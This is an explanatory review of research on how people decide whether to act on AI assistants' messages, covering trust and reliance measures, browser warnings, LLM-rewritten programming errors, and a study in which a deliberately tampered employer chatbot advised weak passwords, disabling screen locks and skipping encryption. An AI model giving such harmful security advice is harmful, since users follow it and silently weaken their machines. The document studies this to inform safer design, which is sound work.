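# How users decide whether to act on an AI assistant's error messages and links

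## The decision a user makes and how experiments measure it

An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that responds to requests in ordinary language. Besides answering questions, assistants explain error messages, give instructions for changing a computer's settings, warn of risks and offer links. The user decides whether to act on each of these messages. Researchers in human-computer interaction and computer security study that decision through experiments, surveys and records of real use. Many of their methods come from older work on alarms and web browser warnings.

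In an invented case, an employee asks the company's assistant why a shared folder will not open. The assistant answers that the laptop's security certificate has expired and offers a link labelled "Renew certificate". The employee can open the link and follow the page's instructions. They can check first, for example by searching the web for the error or ringing the help desk. They can ignore the message and work on something else. They can also ask the assistant again, which takes a few seconds but is a weak check because the second answer comes from the same system.

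To choose well, the employee would need to know things that are not on the screen. The wording is there, and so is the link's address, for anyone who hovers over it and can read one. But the employee cannot see whether the assistant examined the laptop or merely produced a likely explanation, or whether someone has tampered with it. An appeal to authority often leaves nothing to inspect either. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, went through 368,644 recorded exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from an assistant. The assistants invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of these answers and wrote out a web address in 1.33%. (Some of the records may have lost their links on export, so the second figure could be too low.)

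The employee may still not know afterwards whether the advice was correct. If the folder opens, the certificate may have been the problem, or the folder may have come back on its own while a fake page collected the employee's password. Outside feedback, meaning information from a source other than the assistant about whether its advice was correct, may come late or never.

### Trust, reliance and following

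Trust is the user's belief that the assistant or its message is right and safe, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Following means carrying out the instruction in a message, such as opening a link, changing a setting or running a fix. Reliance is adopting the assistant's answer as one's own, and researchers measure it by the choice the user makes. An employee who accepts the assistant's claim that a certificate has expired, and tells a colleague so, has relied on the assistant but has not yet followed an instruction. Verification is checking a message before acting on it.

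Some reliance is a mistake. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. With messages that call for action, over-reliance also takes in following an instruction that does harm. Calibration is the degree to which a user relies more on an assistant when it is right than when it is wrong. Someone who accepts everything has no calibration at all, however good the assistant is. (Engineers use the same word for a model whose expressed confidence matches its accuracy, which is a property of the model and says nothing about its users.)

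Users can easily follow a message they don't trust. Suppose the employee remembers renewing the certificate last month and finds the message odd, but opens the link anyway because a meeting starts in three minutes, the help desk has a queue, and the slides are in the folder. The employee would report low trust on a questionnaire, but a click log would show that they followed the message. Some people who configured a computer with a misleading chatbot similarly followed it despite their doubts.

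*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) is a review built around the distinction between scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification and reliance. It notes that a person can doubt an answer and still rely on it, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a new label reduces reliance on wrong answers in an experiment, readers often have to guess whether participants became suspicious, checked the answers or just disliked the label.

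In the think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI systems as shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, but still relied on them heavily. The pattern was reversed for human experts. The paper attributes this to social factors, as AI scored low on the qualities that make a source believable but high on those that make it comfortable to approach. The interviews can't show how common this is, but they make it hard to treat a trust score as a stand-in for behaviour.

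### Alarms and silence

Research on alarms distinguishes two responses that studies of assistants often don't separate. When a cockpit has a light that warns of ice in the carburettor, the pilot may act when it comes on, and may also stop looking for ice while it stays off. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called the first response compliance and the second reliance. Reliance was defined differently above, so "taking silence as safe" is a clearer name for the second response.

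Heeding a flag and trusting an unflagged link ought to rest on different evidence. An assistant might flag 20 of 100 links as dangerous when only 2 of the 20 are, and miss 1 dangerous link among the other 80. Only one flag in ten is then correct, but 79 of the 80 unflagged links are safe. After 18 false alarms, a user might stop heeding flags and still, with some reason, treat unflagged links as safe. Another assistant might flag only 2 links, both dangerous, and miss 10 others. Its users would have good reason to heed every flag but not to assume that unflagged links are safe. Experiments have disagreed on whether one kind of error weakens both responses.

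People adjust only partly to how valid a warning is. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal using an indicator that sometimes gave a warning. They shifted their responses towards the indicator's real validity but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when they were part of the display the students were judging. An AI assistant's warning usually appears in the same paragraph as its answer, so a worthless one may be hard to ignore for the same reason, but this is a guess based on a very different task.

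An experiment in which every bad message carries a warning measures only how people respond to warnings. To learn whether people assume a message is safe because it has no warning, researchers have to include some bad messages without warnings and a comparison group with no warning system.

### From ratings to changes on a machine

Trust ratings are the least direct measure of what people do, but they can still be informative. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues validated a 12-item trust scale for current AI applications and shortened it to three items. Scores on both versions changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was. The short version also predicted people's intention to rely on the system, though that intention was self-reported too. *Beyond AI Literacy* warns that a high or low score cannot establish good judgment, and Raees and Papangelis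 add that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) measured stated intentions. In the study, 180 working adults in the United States judged phishing emails, which imitate a legitimate sender to get a click or a password. A language model wrote the emails using each participant's own job details. After each email, the participant chose to open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. The odds of choosing to open the link rose by 28% with each added layer of personal detail. This comparison between layers is more informative than the absolute numbers, because participants knew the phishing was simulated, no link worked, and they could not choose to ignore an email, which is how people treat much of their mail. Francia and colleagues state that they did not observe clicking.

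What people say they would do about a warning can differ from what they do. *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings, describes two studies by Sunshine and colleagues. In a survey of 409 people, fewer than half said they would continue to a website after seeing a warning about its certificate. When 100 other people met such warnings in a laboratory on the way to their bank's website, 90% continued in two of the browsers and 55% in the third. The gap is large, but not all of it can be attributed to a difference between intention and action, because the studies used different people and laboratory conditions can distort behavior.

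A changed answer is closer to behaviour. Here the participant decides, sees the AI's advice and may then revise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure. Researchers record the first answer because agreement alone can be coincidence. Someone who already had the right answer before the AI gave it has not relied on the AI. Researchers can then count how often people move from wrong to right on good advice, and how often they keep a right answer against bad advice. Counting only switches is cruder. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants in every condition went from approving a decision to rejecting it after talking with an AI, which shows that the AI influenced them but not whether they benefited. Of the kinds of trust measured in that study, only belief in the AI's competence was significantly linked to reliance.

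In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had participants play a trivia game for points. Participants saw a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. They could rely on the AI, winning points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say that they would look the answer up later, which left their score unchanged. The researchers measured reliance because, unlike trust, which is a state of mind, it can be observed. The stakes were low, since points did not affect pay and nobody had to look anything up.

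Procedures that measure whether people change their answers do not suit error messages very well, because the employee has no first opinion about the certificate to revise. For messages like that one, researchers learn more by logging what people click, and more still by logging what they then do on the machine, such as change a setting, install a program or enter a password. Someone who clicks may look at the page, think again and close it. Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025), in *URL Inspection Tasks*, recorded actual clicks on phishing links by 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan, each of whom managed the inbox of a made-up employee. Because the employee's job and passwords were also made up, a wrong click had no consequences for the participant.

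Experiments need to record whether users check an answer separately from whether they accept it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends tracking which sources people open and what they ask next, because heavy reliance with little checking may signal over-reliance even when the usual scores look fine. A person who accepts every answer without checking it makes no mistakes until the assistant gives a wrong answer.

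Logs of real conversations have the advantage that no experimenter set the task. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort users' replies and found that 28.7% of them checked or challenged what the assistant had just claimed. They counted the other 71.3% as accepting, meaning only that the user went on without visible objection. The logs don't record clicks or browsing elsewhere, so a user who confirmed the answer in a second tab before carrying on is counted the same way as one who never thought about whether it was right.

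### Hiding the purpose of a study

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one condition and researchers compare groups, while in a within-subjects design each participant sees several conditions. Zhou and colleagues preferred a within-subjects design because people differ widely in how they interpret a phrase like "I believe it's", and comparing each person with themselves removes that variation without the expense of recruiting thousands. However, participants who see several versions can work out what the researcher is varying. A repeated warning also doesn't surprise people the way the first one did, which is a reason to test warnings between subjects.

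Many of the studies closest to real behaviour are deception experiments, which hide their purpose from participants until the end so that people behave naturally. Lain and colleagues' consent form described a test of a new interface for an email program. They also included emails without links, which participants only had to read and mark as completed, so that links would not stand out as the point of the study. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier phishing experiment by Egelman and colleagues in which 60 people thought they were in a study about shopping.

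The disguise matters because security is rarely a person's main task. The employee wants the folder, but if the same employee is told that the study concerns dangerous links, looking for them becomes the task. When Dhamija and colleagues asked 22 people to tell real websites from fakes, 15 (68%) clicked straight through a certificate warning. The researchers treated that rate as a minimum because participants knew they should be looking for signs of security. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield et al., 2016) found in two scenario-based experiments that people performed differently when judging whether an email was phishing than when deciding what to do with it. Other changes to the task, such as telling them how common phishing was, made no such difference.

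Laboratory studies can also overstate how readily people continue past warnings. In another certificate study that Akhawe and Felt review, 46% of participants said afterwards that they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. When Schechter and colleagues had some people log in to a bank's website with their own passwords and others with invented ones, 36% of the first group continued past the warning, compared with 53% of all 57 participants. Even a well-disguised study can therefore overstate how readily people continue if they have nothing of their own to lose.

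### Telling good judgment from caution

Even if an experiment logs everything properly, scoring the users is still a problem. Suppose three users receive the same 100 messages from an assistant, 90 good and 10 bad. User A follows all of them. User B follows 80 of the good ones and 4 of the bad, and user C follows 60 of the good ones and 1 of the bad.

| | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|
| Good messages followed | 80 of 90 (88.9%) | 60 of 90 (66.7%) |
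| Bad messages followed | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.47 | 1.71 |
| Bias, c | −0.48 | 0.43 |

C follows fewer bad messages than B, and also fewer good ones. C may be better at telling them apart, or just more reluctant to follow messages. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each message gives the user some impression of soundness, that good messages give a stronger impression on average, and that the user follows any message whose impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that good and bad messages make, and bias is the position of the threshold.

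Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Let H be the share of good messages followed (the hit rate) and F the share of bad ones followed (the false-alarm rate). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half gives 0, larger proportions give positive numbers and smaller ones negative. For B, z(0.889) is 1.22 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.22 + 0.25, or 1.47, and c is −(1.22 − 0.25)/2, or about −0.48. For C the two values are 0.43 and −1.28, which make d′ 1.71 and c 0.43. A d′ of zero means that the user cannot tell good from bad at all, and this is where A ends up, despite following every good message. A negative c means a leaning towards following, a positive one a leaning against. (Researchers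 who count the bad messages as the signal get the same d′ and the opposite sign for c.)

So C discriminates a little better than B, but they differ more in caution. The difference in discrimination is fragile because there are only ten bad messages. If C had followed two of them instead of one, C's d′ would be 1.27, below B's. The formulas also assume that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no data cannot test this assumption, and a record of which messages each user followed is yes-or-no data.

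Neither number shows who behaves more sensibly, because that depends on how much harm a bad message does. If each good message followed counts as 1 and each bad one as a loss of L, B scores 80 − 4L and C scores 60 − L. B scores higher when L is below 20/3, or about 6.7. B's policy is therefore better if a bad link wastes five times as much as a good one saves, but C's is better if a bad link empties a bank account. When L is below about 1.7, A's policy of following everything is the best of the three.

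The rarity of bad messages matters as much. If the same ten bad messages were mixed with 990 good ones, and B and C followed each kind at the same rates as before, B would follow 880 good messages and C 660, and B would stay ahead until L reached about 73. Most people's experience of a decent assistant is probably closer to this mix. Being willing to follow its messages then isn't foolish, though it becomes harmful when the rare bad message is very bad.

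Canfield et al. applied the same theory to phishing. Their participants were cautious but still vulnerable, because they had limited ability to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. Those who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat an email as legitimate. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) later concluded in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* that changing people's bias brings more net benefit than raising their sensitivity. That result is about phishing, where one click can do serious harm. When nearly all of an assistant's links are sound, the same advice could deprive users of help that is worth more than the harm it prevents.

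### What browser warnings taught

Web browsers provide the largest record of how people respond to computer messages that call for a decision. A browser warning is interruptive, meaning that it stops the task until the user responds. A static disclaimer is a general notice, shown once, that a system may be wrong or unsafe. Designers of warnings for AI agents, which use tools such as email or code to carry out tasks for a user, now have to choose between interruptive warnings and static disclaimers.

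Laboratory studies from the 2000s had made security experts pessimistic about warnings. In a field study, Akhawe and Felt analyzed 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to consenting users, mostly in May and June 2013. A browser warning's click-through rate is how often users proceed past it, so a low rate is good. (For an ordinary link, the term means how often users open it.) Firefox users proceeded past 7.2% of warnings about malicious software and 9.1% of those about phishing, compared with 23.2% and 18.0% for Chrome users. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, also put Chrome's average for malicious software at a fifth. Users turned back at most of these warnings. They proceeded more often past warnings that the browser could not confirm a website's identity, typically because of a problem with its certificate. Firefox users proceeded past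 33.0% of these and Chrome users past 70.2%.

Part of that last gap comes from how decisions were counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a person meets two faulty sites, leaves one for good and visits the other nine times. The same behaviour produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. To interpret a click-through rate for an assistant's links, readers likewise need to know whether it counts people, links or occasions.

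Certificate warnings are often false alarms caused by badly configured websites, and the browsers could not record which warnings were false. This makes the 70.2% figure hard to judge, because it includes both users who ignored danger and users who correctly decided there was none. The data also came only from people who had agreed to share them, about 1% of users in Firefox's case.

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated message, appears in how quickly users proceed past warnings. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users proceeded past 81.8% of them, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users proceeded past 57.4% of those, taking about a second longer. Akhawe and Felt call the pattern consistent with warning fatigue. Field data can't establish much more than that because nobody assigned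 the errors at random. Users may instead have responded differently to expired certificates because the error is more surprising on a site that worked last week.

Two of their other findings bear on assistants. First, extra clicks put few people off. Of the Firefox users who reached the second of three steps, 84% completed the third, as though they had already decided to continue. Second, hardly anyone opened the explanations. Chrome users pressed "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox users opened "Technical Details".

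Lain and colleagues later tested ways to break the habit. In their control group, 74% of phishing emails succeeded. The figure was 57% when participants saw the address again and only had to confirm it. It was no better, at 61%, when they had to drag pieces of the address back into place in a puzzle that allowed no wrong answers. It fell to 35% when they had to pick out, highlight or retype the part of the address that identifies the site, which took seven to ten seconds each time. Having to work out where the link led helped more than effort alone. Lain and colleagues advise using such tasks sparingly.

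A warning's design can also change what people do without changing what they understand. Researchers at Google and the University of Pennsylvania redesigned the certificate warning so that its graphics steered people towards the safe choice. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that many more users then made that choice, but few understood what the threat was or which of their data was at risk, whichever wording the researchers tried.

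## Programming error messages rewritten by a language model

Programming errors make a good test of whether people can act on a computer's message, because it is easy to check whether the program works afterwards. A compiler translates the code a person writes into instructions for the machine. When it reaches something it cannot translate, it stops and prints an error message, usually a line number and a few words of diagnosis. Python, which many beginners learn first, has an interpreter that runs the code directly and prints a similar message when it cannot continue.

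Beginners need compiler error messages most but are least able to use them. Becker, who studied students learning Java, notes that they have little experience, so they rely mainly on these messages to fix mistakes and often find them discouraging. The messages contain jargon, and some are misleading because the compiler may fail far from the actual mistake. Precise advice would require some understanding of what the programmer meant, and Salmon and Santos (2025) point out in *Debugging Without Error Messages* that this is hard to build into a compiler.

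Researchers rewrote error messages by hand for years before language models, with mixed results. Students in Becker's experiment made fewer errors with improved messages. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) recounts another experiment, by Denny and colleagues, in which improved messages brought no significant benefit.

A language model gives much better advice when it can read the student's code as well as the error message. In earlier work that Salmon and Santos cite, GPT-4 explained and fixed the error perfectly 11% of the time from the message alone, and 79% of the time when it also had the code. But scores like these come from expert programmers who read the explanations, not from the students who need them.

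### One mistake in three versions

In C, a programmer can name a constant with a line such as "#define SIZE 10". Before the main translation starts, a step called preprocessing replaces SIZE with 10 throughout the program. In *Not the Silver Bullet*, Santos and Becker (2024) gave students a program that had #const instead of #define. The mistake is understandable because "const" is a real word in C with a related meaning.

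The compiler's own message for this mistake is a single line, which in GCC, a widely used C compiler, reads "invalid preprocessing directive #const". The message is accurate and names the offending word, but a student who has never heard of a preprocessing directive learns only that something about #const is wrong. The second version was a short note by an expert. Such a note only needs to say that C has no #const and that the word to use is #define. The third version, by GPT-4, was a long explanation with corrected code. It contained the whole answer, but the student had to search it for the one word they needed.

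### Six broken C programs

Santos and Becker asked 106 students to fix six broken C programs. For each program, they randomly assigned the student one of the three kinds of message and measured how long the student took to fix the fault. This time reflects what students did rather than their opinion of the message, but it is an imperfect measure of whether they followed the message, because a student can fix a program without reading it.

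GPT-4's explanations beat the compiler's messages in only one of the six tasks. In another, students were faster with the compiler's message. The expert's notes did best overall, and students also rated them highest. Santos and Becker report in their results that the notes beat GPT-4's explanations in four tasks, but in their conclusion they say five.

The notes helped, so students were not simply ignoring the messages and looking only at the code. GPT-4's messages therefore did poorly because of something in the messages themselves.

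The result is partly dated, since GPT-4 is from 2023 and newer models make fewer mistakes. But GPT-4 already had the right answer to the #const error, so a newer model would have to help in some way other than accuracy, such as by being brief. The expert is also hard to beat, because someone who knows exactly which mistake is in the program can write a much better message than a compiler, whose messages must work for every program.

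### Python messages that people liked

*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju, August 2026) reports a similar test in Python. Each of 103 paid online participants tried to fix one program with the help of one error message. A third saw the interpreter's own message. Another third saw a "pragmatic" rewrite of about 25 words or fewer, which named the error and the line and hinted at a fix. The rest saw a "contingent" rewrite of three to five sentences, which also suggested what the programmer had probably been trying to do. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that researchers can run on their own machines, generated both kinds of rewrite.

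The researchers designed the short rewrite for experienced programmers and the longer one for beginners. They then assigned the versions at random to see whether matching the version to the programmer's experience mattered. Participants had three attempts, and after each failure the editor restored the original code. A repair counted only if the error was gone and the program passed hidden tests.

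| Participants who fixed the program | Interpreter's message | Short rewrite | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | 6 of 13 (46%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| More skilled | 15 of 22 (68%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| All | 21 of 35 (60%) | 25 of 35 (71%) | 24 of 33 (73%) |

Participants did slightly better overall with the rewritten messages, but Moraru and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in debugging performance. Those who succeeded took an average of 416 seconds with the interpreter's message, 325 with the short rewrite and 424 with the longer one, though times varied greatly within each group. If anything, the longer rewrite suited the more skilled participants, the opposite of what Moraru had predicted in a 2025 master's thesis of the same title. However, each version was tested with 12 or 13 beginners, so two or three people could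 have reversed the pattern.

The ratings were much clearer. Participants found the short rewrite easier to understand than the interpreter's message, with simpler vocabulary and a more respectful tone. They also felt it wasted less of their effort and helped them more in recognising the underlying concept. The longer rewrite also scored better than the interpreter's message on several of these measures, though the more skilled participants found it wordy. Moraru and colleagues conclude that perceived helpfulness should not be used as a proxy for effectiveness.

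The conclusion is sensible, but the contrast between the ratings and the repairs is less clear than it looks. Participants gave their ratings after the repair task, when they knew whether they had succeeded, so some ratings may reflect how the task went. A five-point rating also provides more information per person than a yes-or-no repair result, so a study of this size could easily have found a significant difference in the ratings and none in the repairs, even if the rewrites had improved both by a similar amount.

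### Whether the samples were too small

The Python study was almost certainly too small to reliably detect an improvement of the size it observed. A standard calculation from the table puts the short rewrite's advantage in repairs at 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −11 to +34, so the data are compatible with modest harm, no effect or a very large benefit. A study would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 60% to 72%. This one had 35 in each group, which would give it the same chance only if the true success rate rose from 60% to about 88%.

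One of the four programs also accounts for much of the apparent gain. It had an unclosed quotation at line 17, but the interpreter reported the error at line 36. Three of the nine people who saw the interpreter's message fixed the program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw a rewrite, which identified the right line. On the other three programs, the success rates were 69% with the interpreter's message and 75% with a rewrite. These samples are too small to prove anything, but the results fit the idea that a rewrite helps most when the original message sends people to the wrong place, because it then adds information instead of only rewording the message.

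Santos and Becker had about 35 students per message on each program, enough to detect large differences in speed but not small ones. The ties between GPT-4's messages and the compiler's are therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good. The small groups are less of a problem for the finding that the expert's notes worked better, since that difference showed up anyway.

The largest trial, reported in *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* (Wang, Mitchell and Piech, 2024), had a different result. It covered 8,762 students from 146 countries in a free online Python course, who were randomly assigned different types of error message. Students who received GPT-generated messages repeated an error on the next attempt 23.1% less often than those who received standard messages, and needed 34.8% fewer additional attempts to resolve it. These students were doing coursework,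 whereas Santos and Becker's were repairing programs chosen for them. This is the best evidence available in terms of size and realism, and it makes it hard to argue that rewritten messages have no effect.

Wang and colleagues' result contradicts Santos and Becker's less directly than it seems to, because Wang and colleagues counted attempts and Santos and Becker measured time. A student who spends a minute reading a long explanation and then gets the fix right needs fewer attempts but may not save time. Mihaylova and colleagues found something similar in a web development course where AI feedback supplemented the ordinary test results. Between January and May 2026, students who received a fuller diagnosis needed fewer attempts than students without AI feedback, but took longer to solve the exercise. The previous autumn, students with AI feedback had needed both fewer attempts and less time.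 The comparison between the two periods is rough, since the model changed between them and students in the later one had chosen to switch the feedback on.

In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) followed 215 students in a Python course. Failed submissions received a short hint in plain language, an AI-written test case or no AI feedback. The next submission improved 34.5% of the time after a hint and 31.4% of the time without AI feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the odds of eventually solving the problem were about 2.3 times as high with hints, a benefit that an experiment could miss if it stopped after one or two attempts. Heickal and Lan caution that their results are associations, because students received feedback only when they failed.

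Their test cases give rare evidence of what happens when the help is wrong. Each was supposed to pair an input that made the student's program fail with the correct output. In 24% of them the stated output was wrong, so even the instructor's solution failed. Students given invalid test cases had substantially lower pass rates than students given valid ones. The invalid tests may have misled them, or the model may have written worse tests for programs with worse errors. Neither Santos and Becker nor Moraru and colleagues set out to test incorrect messages, so their experiments can't show whether students over-rely on the model's help or whether a good explanation makes a wrong answer easier to accept.

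### Why a correct message may fail to help

Students might copy the fix without understanding it, which could explain poor performance later but not slow repairs, since copying should be quick. Copying can't explain the Python result either, because Moraru and colleagues blocked copying and pasting and told the model not to put the corrected code in the short rewrite.

The evidence on later performance is mixed and, on balance, mildly reassuring. In *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance*, Pankiewicz and Baker (2024) gave GPT-4 hints to about half of 97 beginners learning C#, but only for the first half of the problems in each module. The hints spelled out the fix, down to which line needed a semicolon, and most of the students who rated them found them very or extremely useful. While students had the hints, they did slightly worse than the control group on three of the six most common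 errors. After the hints stopped, they did better than the control group on five of the six. The exception was an error about converting between data types, which takes more understanding than a missing semicolon. If the students had only been copying, they should have fallen behind when the hints stopped. But Pankiewicz and Baker read these differences off charts without testing them for significance, and 36 of the 97 beginners never submitted anything.

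Mihaylova and colleagues found that students solved final-project exercises slightly less often if they had earlier received AI feedback in the same part of the course (95.6% of the time, versus 98.1% if they had not). But the students who later received feedback were already slower on project steps they began before their first hint, so they may simply have been struggling more.

Another possibility is that the fix comes too late in the message. GPT-4's answer to the #const error makes this plausible, but there is no direct evidence because none of these experiments moved the same fix from the end of a message to the beginning. Both Python rewrites opened with the error type and line number, but neither produced a clear gain.

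The data give more support to length and reading time. Mihaylova and colleagues found that for every additional 205 characters of feedback, roughly 35 words, the odds that the next submission was correct fell by about half. Students also took about 25% longer to resubmit and needed about 21% more attempts afterwards. Reading could account for much of the delay. About half of all resubmissions after a first mistake in this course came within a minute, so a 25% delay is about 15 seconds, and reading 35 words at an ordinary speed takes eight or nine seconds. But reading time can't explain why the next submission was more often wrong. A model probably writes more when there is more wrong with the program, and Mihaylova and colleagues say they have not shown that shortening a message would help.

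The closest thing to an experimental test is a 2025 study by Santos, Salmon and Hammer, which Mihaylova and colleagues summarise. Participants fixed errors faster with explanations from a version of GPT-4o that had received extra training for the task than with explanations from ordinary GPT-4o. Brevity may be the reason. When Salmon and Santos gave the older GPT-3.5 extra training on 60 handwritten explanations, its explanations became shorter and lost their irrelevant remarks, but were no more accurate. Participants in the 2025 study nevertheless preferred the explanations from ordinary GPT-4o, so a company that relied on their preference would have chosen the version that led to slower fixes.

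## Security instructions from an organisation's own chatbot

Unlike a student who follows a bad hint and sees the program still fail, an employee who weakens a laptop's security on a chatbot's advice will probably notice nothing, because the laptop works as well as before. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested what people do with such advice. They gave 15 people a work laptop to set up and a chatbot supposedly from their employer. They had secretly altered the chatbot so that some of its advice was harmful.

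### Five tasks on a work laptop

The participants all knew Windows, and none worked in cybersecurity. Five had not used an AI chatbot in the previous month. The researchers told participants that the study would evaluate how useful a new cybersecurity chatbot was. In the scenario, a company had hired the participant to work from home and had rushed out a new laptop without setting it up. The company had also supplied a chatbot trained to give security advice. The laptop was a virtual machine, a working copy of Windows running inside another computer, so participants could change real settings without endangering a physical device.

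Each participant had to choose a password, set up antivirus software, configure the firewall (which filters network connections), decide whether to encrypt the drive, and set how long the screen should wait before locking. The order of the tasks varied between participants, but the chatbot always gave sound advice on the first three tasks a participant did and bad advice on the last two, so each task came with sound advice for some participants and bad advice for others.

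Participants decided for themselves when they had finished a task. They then said whether they had succeeded and rated the chatbot's helpfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Software recorded their actions in Windows, so the researchers could compare the chatbot's advice with what participants did and what they said they had done.

| Task | Bad advice | Reason that came with it | Trusted the chatbot | Distrusted it |
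|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | Long passwords are outdated | 2 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run several programs at once | One may catch what another misses | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open ports 20 and 21 and set the network to "private" | None reported | 3 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | Encryption is slow, hard to set up and unnecessary here | 1 | 4 |
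| Screen lock | Turn it off, or choose the longest delay | It is more convenient | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns count only people who received the bad advice on that task.

### How many people followed the bad advice

Lit and colleagues report that eight participants carried out all the bad advice and four carried out some of it, and that participants used it to complete 16 of the 30 tasks. These figures are inconsistent, because eight people following the advice on both their tasks would already account for all 16, leaving none for the other four. The paper also describes at least eight people who did not follow the advice on one or both of their tasks, so no more than seven can have followed all of it. The eight and the four may have been swapped, since four people following the advice on both tasks and eight following it on one would make exactly 16.

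Twelve of the 15 participants followed at least some bad advice. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 52% to 96%. The experiment can show that ordinary people will weaken a computer's security on a chatbot's advice, but not how common this is.

When the chatbot gave bad advice, trust fell much further than task completion. Participants trusted the chatbot on 34 of 42 tasks with sound advice (81%) and on 11 of 28 with bad advice (39%). They reported completing 34 of 46 tasks with sound advice (74%) and 22 of 30 with bad advice (73%). Some completed a task by ignoring the advice, so completing a task did not always mean following the advice. Still, participants followed the bad advice on 16 tasks but trusted the chatbot on only 11.

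The totals in those sentences are slightly off. Fifteen people each doing three sound tasks and two bad ones should give totals of 45 and 30, so the completion table has one task too many and the trust table has five too few. These errors can't explain a fall from 81% to 39%, but they matter more for individual tasks, where one person can turn a majority into a tie. For example, according to the paper's discussion, most participants trusted the bad password advice, but in its table two trusted it and three distrusted it.

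### What people already knew

Participants resisted the chatbot's instructions most when they could picture the danger. It takes no technical knowledge to see that a passer-by can use an unlocked laptop, and five of the six people told to turn off the screen lock distrusted the chatbot. Only one accepted its argument that the risk was small and turned the lock off. Encryption was less familiar, but people could still see why a company would want its data protected. After the chatbot told them encryption was unnecessary, several asked it how to encrypt the drive anyway and followed its directions, which were accurate. Another participant encrypted a single folder, reasoning that some encryption had to be better than none.

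With antivirus software, common sense pointed the wrong way. Running two programs at once is a bad idea because they can interfere with each other, but it sounds like putting a second lock on a door. One participant called it "a smart move". Another told the researcher that they had no expertise and that it sounded good. The two who objected to running several programs both happened to know that people should run only one. General suspicion of AI was less useful than that one fact. (One person avoided the bad advice by accident, by asking only about brands, and then installed an antivirus company's web browser after the chatbot wrongly claimed that it would help keep the computer safe.)

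The firewall advice was even harder to judge. According to the task description, the employee would need to send and receive text files, and ports 20 and 21 are traditionally used for file transfer. Someone who knew a little about ports might therefore have found the advice more convincing than someone who knew nothing. Even expertise may not be enough to judge such advice, since technical experts also did poorly in an experiment with a tampered agent.

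Lit and colleagues had expected people to spot the bad password advice easily. One participant did, and refused to use three letters. Others chose short passwords or the names of people and pets. The researchers suggest that people are so used to websites with different password rules that they took "long passwords are outdated" as one more change. This is a guess, and participants gave no clear reasons. The experiment also didn't include people who chose a password without a chatbot, some of whom would surely have used a pet's name too.

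The experiment did not test the same bad advice without reasons, so it cannot show whether plausible reasons persuaded people to follow it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) compared moral advice with and without reasons. People found advice with reasons more plausible but did not follow it any more often, and there were signs that they found advice plausible because they had followed it. The participant who praised the second antivirus program also commented after the task, so the praise may partly have been a way to justify what they had already done. However, moral judgments are very different from decisions about firewall settings, and a person who knows nothing about antivirus software has more need of a reason.

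Participants also judged the advice by the directions that came with it. Their trust tended to rise when the chatbot correctly described where to find a setting, even if changing that setting was a mistake. One participant was told to disable the screen lock, thought this was wrong and left the lock on, but still raised their trust rating from 2 to 3. The chat log suggests that they raised it because the directions to the settings page were right. Another lost all trust in the firewall advice after mistakenly trying to apply it in the antivirus program's settings. Directions are the only part of the advice that users can check immediately, by looking for the button. Lit and colleagues propose displaying directions separately from the advice so that good directions do not make bad advice seem more trustworthy, but they have not tested this.

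### Following advice they did not trust

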